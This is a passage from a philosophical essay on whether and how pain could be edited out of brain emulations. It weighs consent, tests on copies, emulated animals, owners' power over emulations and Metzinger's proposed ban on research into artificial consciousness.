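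The emulation can also decide for herself. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that no one should make an artificial mind work without its informed consent if it can give such consent. They add that engineered consent does not reliably protect a mind. Bradley and Saad see a further problem for Emma, because OpenMind would need her consent to the process that teaches her to consent.

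An edit to pain is less circular than that if the editor asks the runner first, while her values are still her own. After a trial period the editor can ask her again, then undo the edit and ask a third time. If she approves each time, and someone independent of the company has advised her, her consent is about as good as a patient's. If she approves only while the edit is in place, the tests for asymbolia matter. Someone who no longer flinches from a hammer may be refusing to have the edit undone because she has stopped caring what happens to her.

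A company can also cheat without editing anyone. Suppose that the runner would agree to a bad edit in only 2% of the moods and situations in which the company might ask her. If it starts 100 copies in different circumstances, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The company can then keep that copy and delete the rest. OpenMind already does something similar for many office tasks. It makes Emma believe that she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, because it finds that she is most productive in that state. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A copy's consent should count only if the company also reports how many times it asked.

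How much evidence of consent we should demand depends on who benefits. Bradley and Saad compare donating a kidney to a stranger with having a routine medical procedure. Doctors need much stronger evidence that the donor understands and agrees, because the operation does not benefit her. Removing the runner's backache is like the routine procedure, but removing her pain so that a company can profit from her work in a dangerous virtual factory is more like the kidney donation.

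### Trying the edit on a copy

A careful editor would want to test the edit on a copy of the runner first, but the test could hurt the copy if emulations can feel. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, so any pain the copy feels is additional pain. Bradley and Saad argue that benefits to later emulations do not make up for wronging an earlier one, just as a thief can't make up for stealing by giving a stranger a generous present.

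The runner could agree to the trial before the editor copies her, knowing that one of the two resulting emulations will be the test subject. Both would then remember agreeing. But the test subject would have her own reasons to withdraw, and she should be able to stop the trial without the other's permission.

Ending the trial is harder. If the copy has run for ten minutes, deleting her resembles a sedative making a patient forget a short procedure, since her twin carries on with nearly the same memories. After a year she has a life of her own, and deleting her looks much more like killing someone. There is no obvious point at which one becomes the other.

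The editor could save the copy instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early artificial minds so that they can benefit later. Bradley and Saad are sceptical about backups and ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys them. A saved file feels nothing, so saving is at least better than deletion, but it gives her little assurance of being restarted unless somebody has set a date for the restart and paid for it.

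For a mild edit, the editor could avoid the problem by testing it on the runner herself instead of on a copy. That creates no extra person, and the runner can compare the two states from memory. But she has no unedited twin for comparison, and her brain may adapt during the trial in ways that make the edit dangerous to undo quickly. The argument for using a copy is strongest for edits that might do lasting damage, but a copy also has the most reason to refuse those edits.

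### Animals that cannot agree

An emulated mouse can't consent to the edit or to the experiment that prompts it, but if it puts effort into switching off damage signals, that choice is a reason to switch them off. But a mouse can't weigh a comfortable month against an injury next year, so somebody has to decide for it, and the obvious candidate is the researcher who owns it.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that existing rules would restrain that researcher. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and a law for emulated animals might exclude emulations of the same species. He suggests letting other people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give plaintiffs an interest in some abuse occurring, and hopes that the makers' insurers would keep it in check.

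Lawsuits would help with some kinds of abuse, such as an owner hurting an emulated dog for fun, but a court would find it much harder to decide whether a researcher wronged an emulated mouse by removing its pain or by leaving it in. A simple default would be to remove pain that neither protects the animal nor serves the experiment, and to require the researcher to justify any that remains. This keeps Sandberg's caution while still protecting the animal.

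### Living at someone else's mercy

Chomanski is mainly concerned with dependence on someone who can rewrite you. He borrows a definition on which one person is extremely vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from the other person, and that person is free to withhold it. An emulation needs electricity, memory and a mind that nobody tampers with, and it might depend on one company for all three.

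Chomanski imagines a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a child who would probably have a decent life. The condition is that the child will carry a device that lets Balthasar change its moods, intelligence and personality, or kill it, by remote control. Chomanski argues that Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, but not if most people enjoyed cruelty, so the answer depends on how we can expect people to use such power. An editor of an emulation would have very similar powers, including the power to turn off pain for good or bad reasons.

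Real people fall somewhere between these worlds, and so do the officials who would supervise them. Chomanski cites studies in which child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. He therefore wants emulations to earn money and buy protection from competing agencies. An agency that protected its customers badly would lose them to a rival, so even selfish owners would have a reason to protect them well.

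The best reply is that a customer has to be able to leave. A company that controls an emulation's hardware can block her messages to a rival agency, or edit out her wish to send them. Chomanski partly answers this by suggesting that agencies would look for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring energy use. But an agency that finds one still needs a court's permission to enter, and he distrusts the people who would run the courts as much as he distrusts anyone else. An emulation too damaged to work also couldn't pay an agency.

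Removing pain makes this worse, because someone who doesn't mind being hurt has less reason to pay for protection and is less likely to call for help, even if the injuries are ruining her life in other ways. Bostrom and Shulman propose something closer to child protection services, including a digital inspector that could examine everything inside a private computer, report any crime, and then forget the rest. This looks like the better model for edited emulations, because an inspector can look for harm without waiting for a complaint. The agencies could work alongside it and would still be useful to emulations who could pay.

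### Not creating such minds

Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should be in a position to make these decisions yet. In his 2021 paper "Artificial Suffering", he proposed a worldwide ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we have no accepted theory of consciousness or of suffering, that artificial minds could vastly outnumber all the animals that have ever lived, and that suffering on that scale might be impossible to stop once it began. He also thinks artificial minds might suffer in ways we could not recognise.

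An edit that reliably removed bad feelings would answer much of this, since Metzinger holds that a being without them cannot suffer. But removing the unpleasantness of pain would leave fear, grief and any unfamiliar states a faulty emulation might have. Researchers also can't confirm that the edit works without running an emulation that might suffer if it doesn't, and the ban would prohibit that test.

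Critics of a ban often say that if careful people stop, careless ones will do the work instead, and Chomanski makes a similar point about black markets. Bradley and Saad respond to a related excuse, that companies are in a race, by arguing that every company that acts on it helps create the race by giving the others the same reason to hurry.

A better reply concerns someone who is dying and wants to be emulated. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a person can survive as an emulation. If they are right, a ban until 2050 could deprive her of the rest of her life to protect her from a risk she understands and accepts. Metzinger's argument is weaker against her than against a company that wants a million workers, because she would be taking the risk for her own benefit.

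Her consent would still cover only herself. Before anyone could offer her a reliable emulation, researchers would have to build less reliable ones, probably beginning with mice. The mice could not consent, and the first human volunteers would know very little about what they were accepting. A narrower ban could address this problem by allowing researchers to scan brains and to simulate a spinal cord or a visual system separately, while forbidding them to run a whole mammalian brain until they had a tested way to detect distress and stop it. The dying woman might not live long enough to be emulated under such a ban, which is a real drawback.
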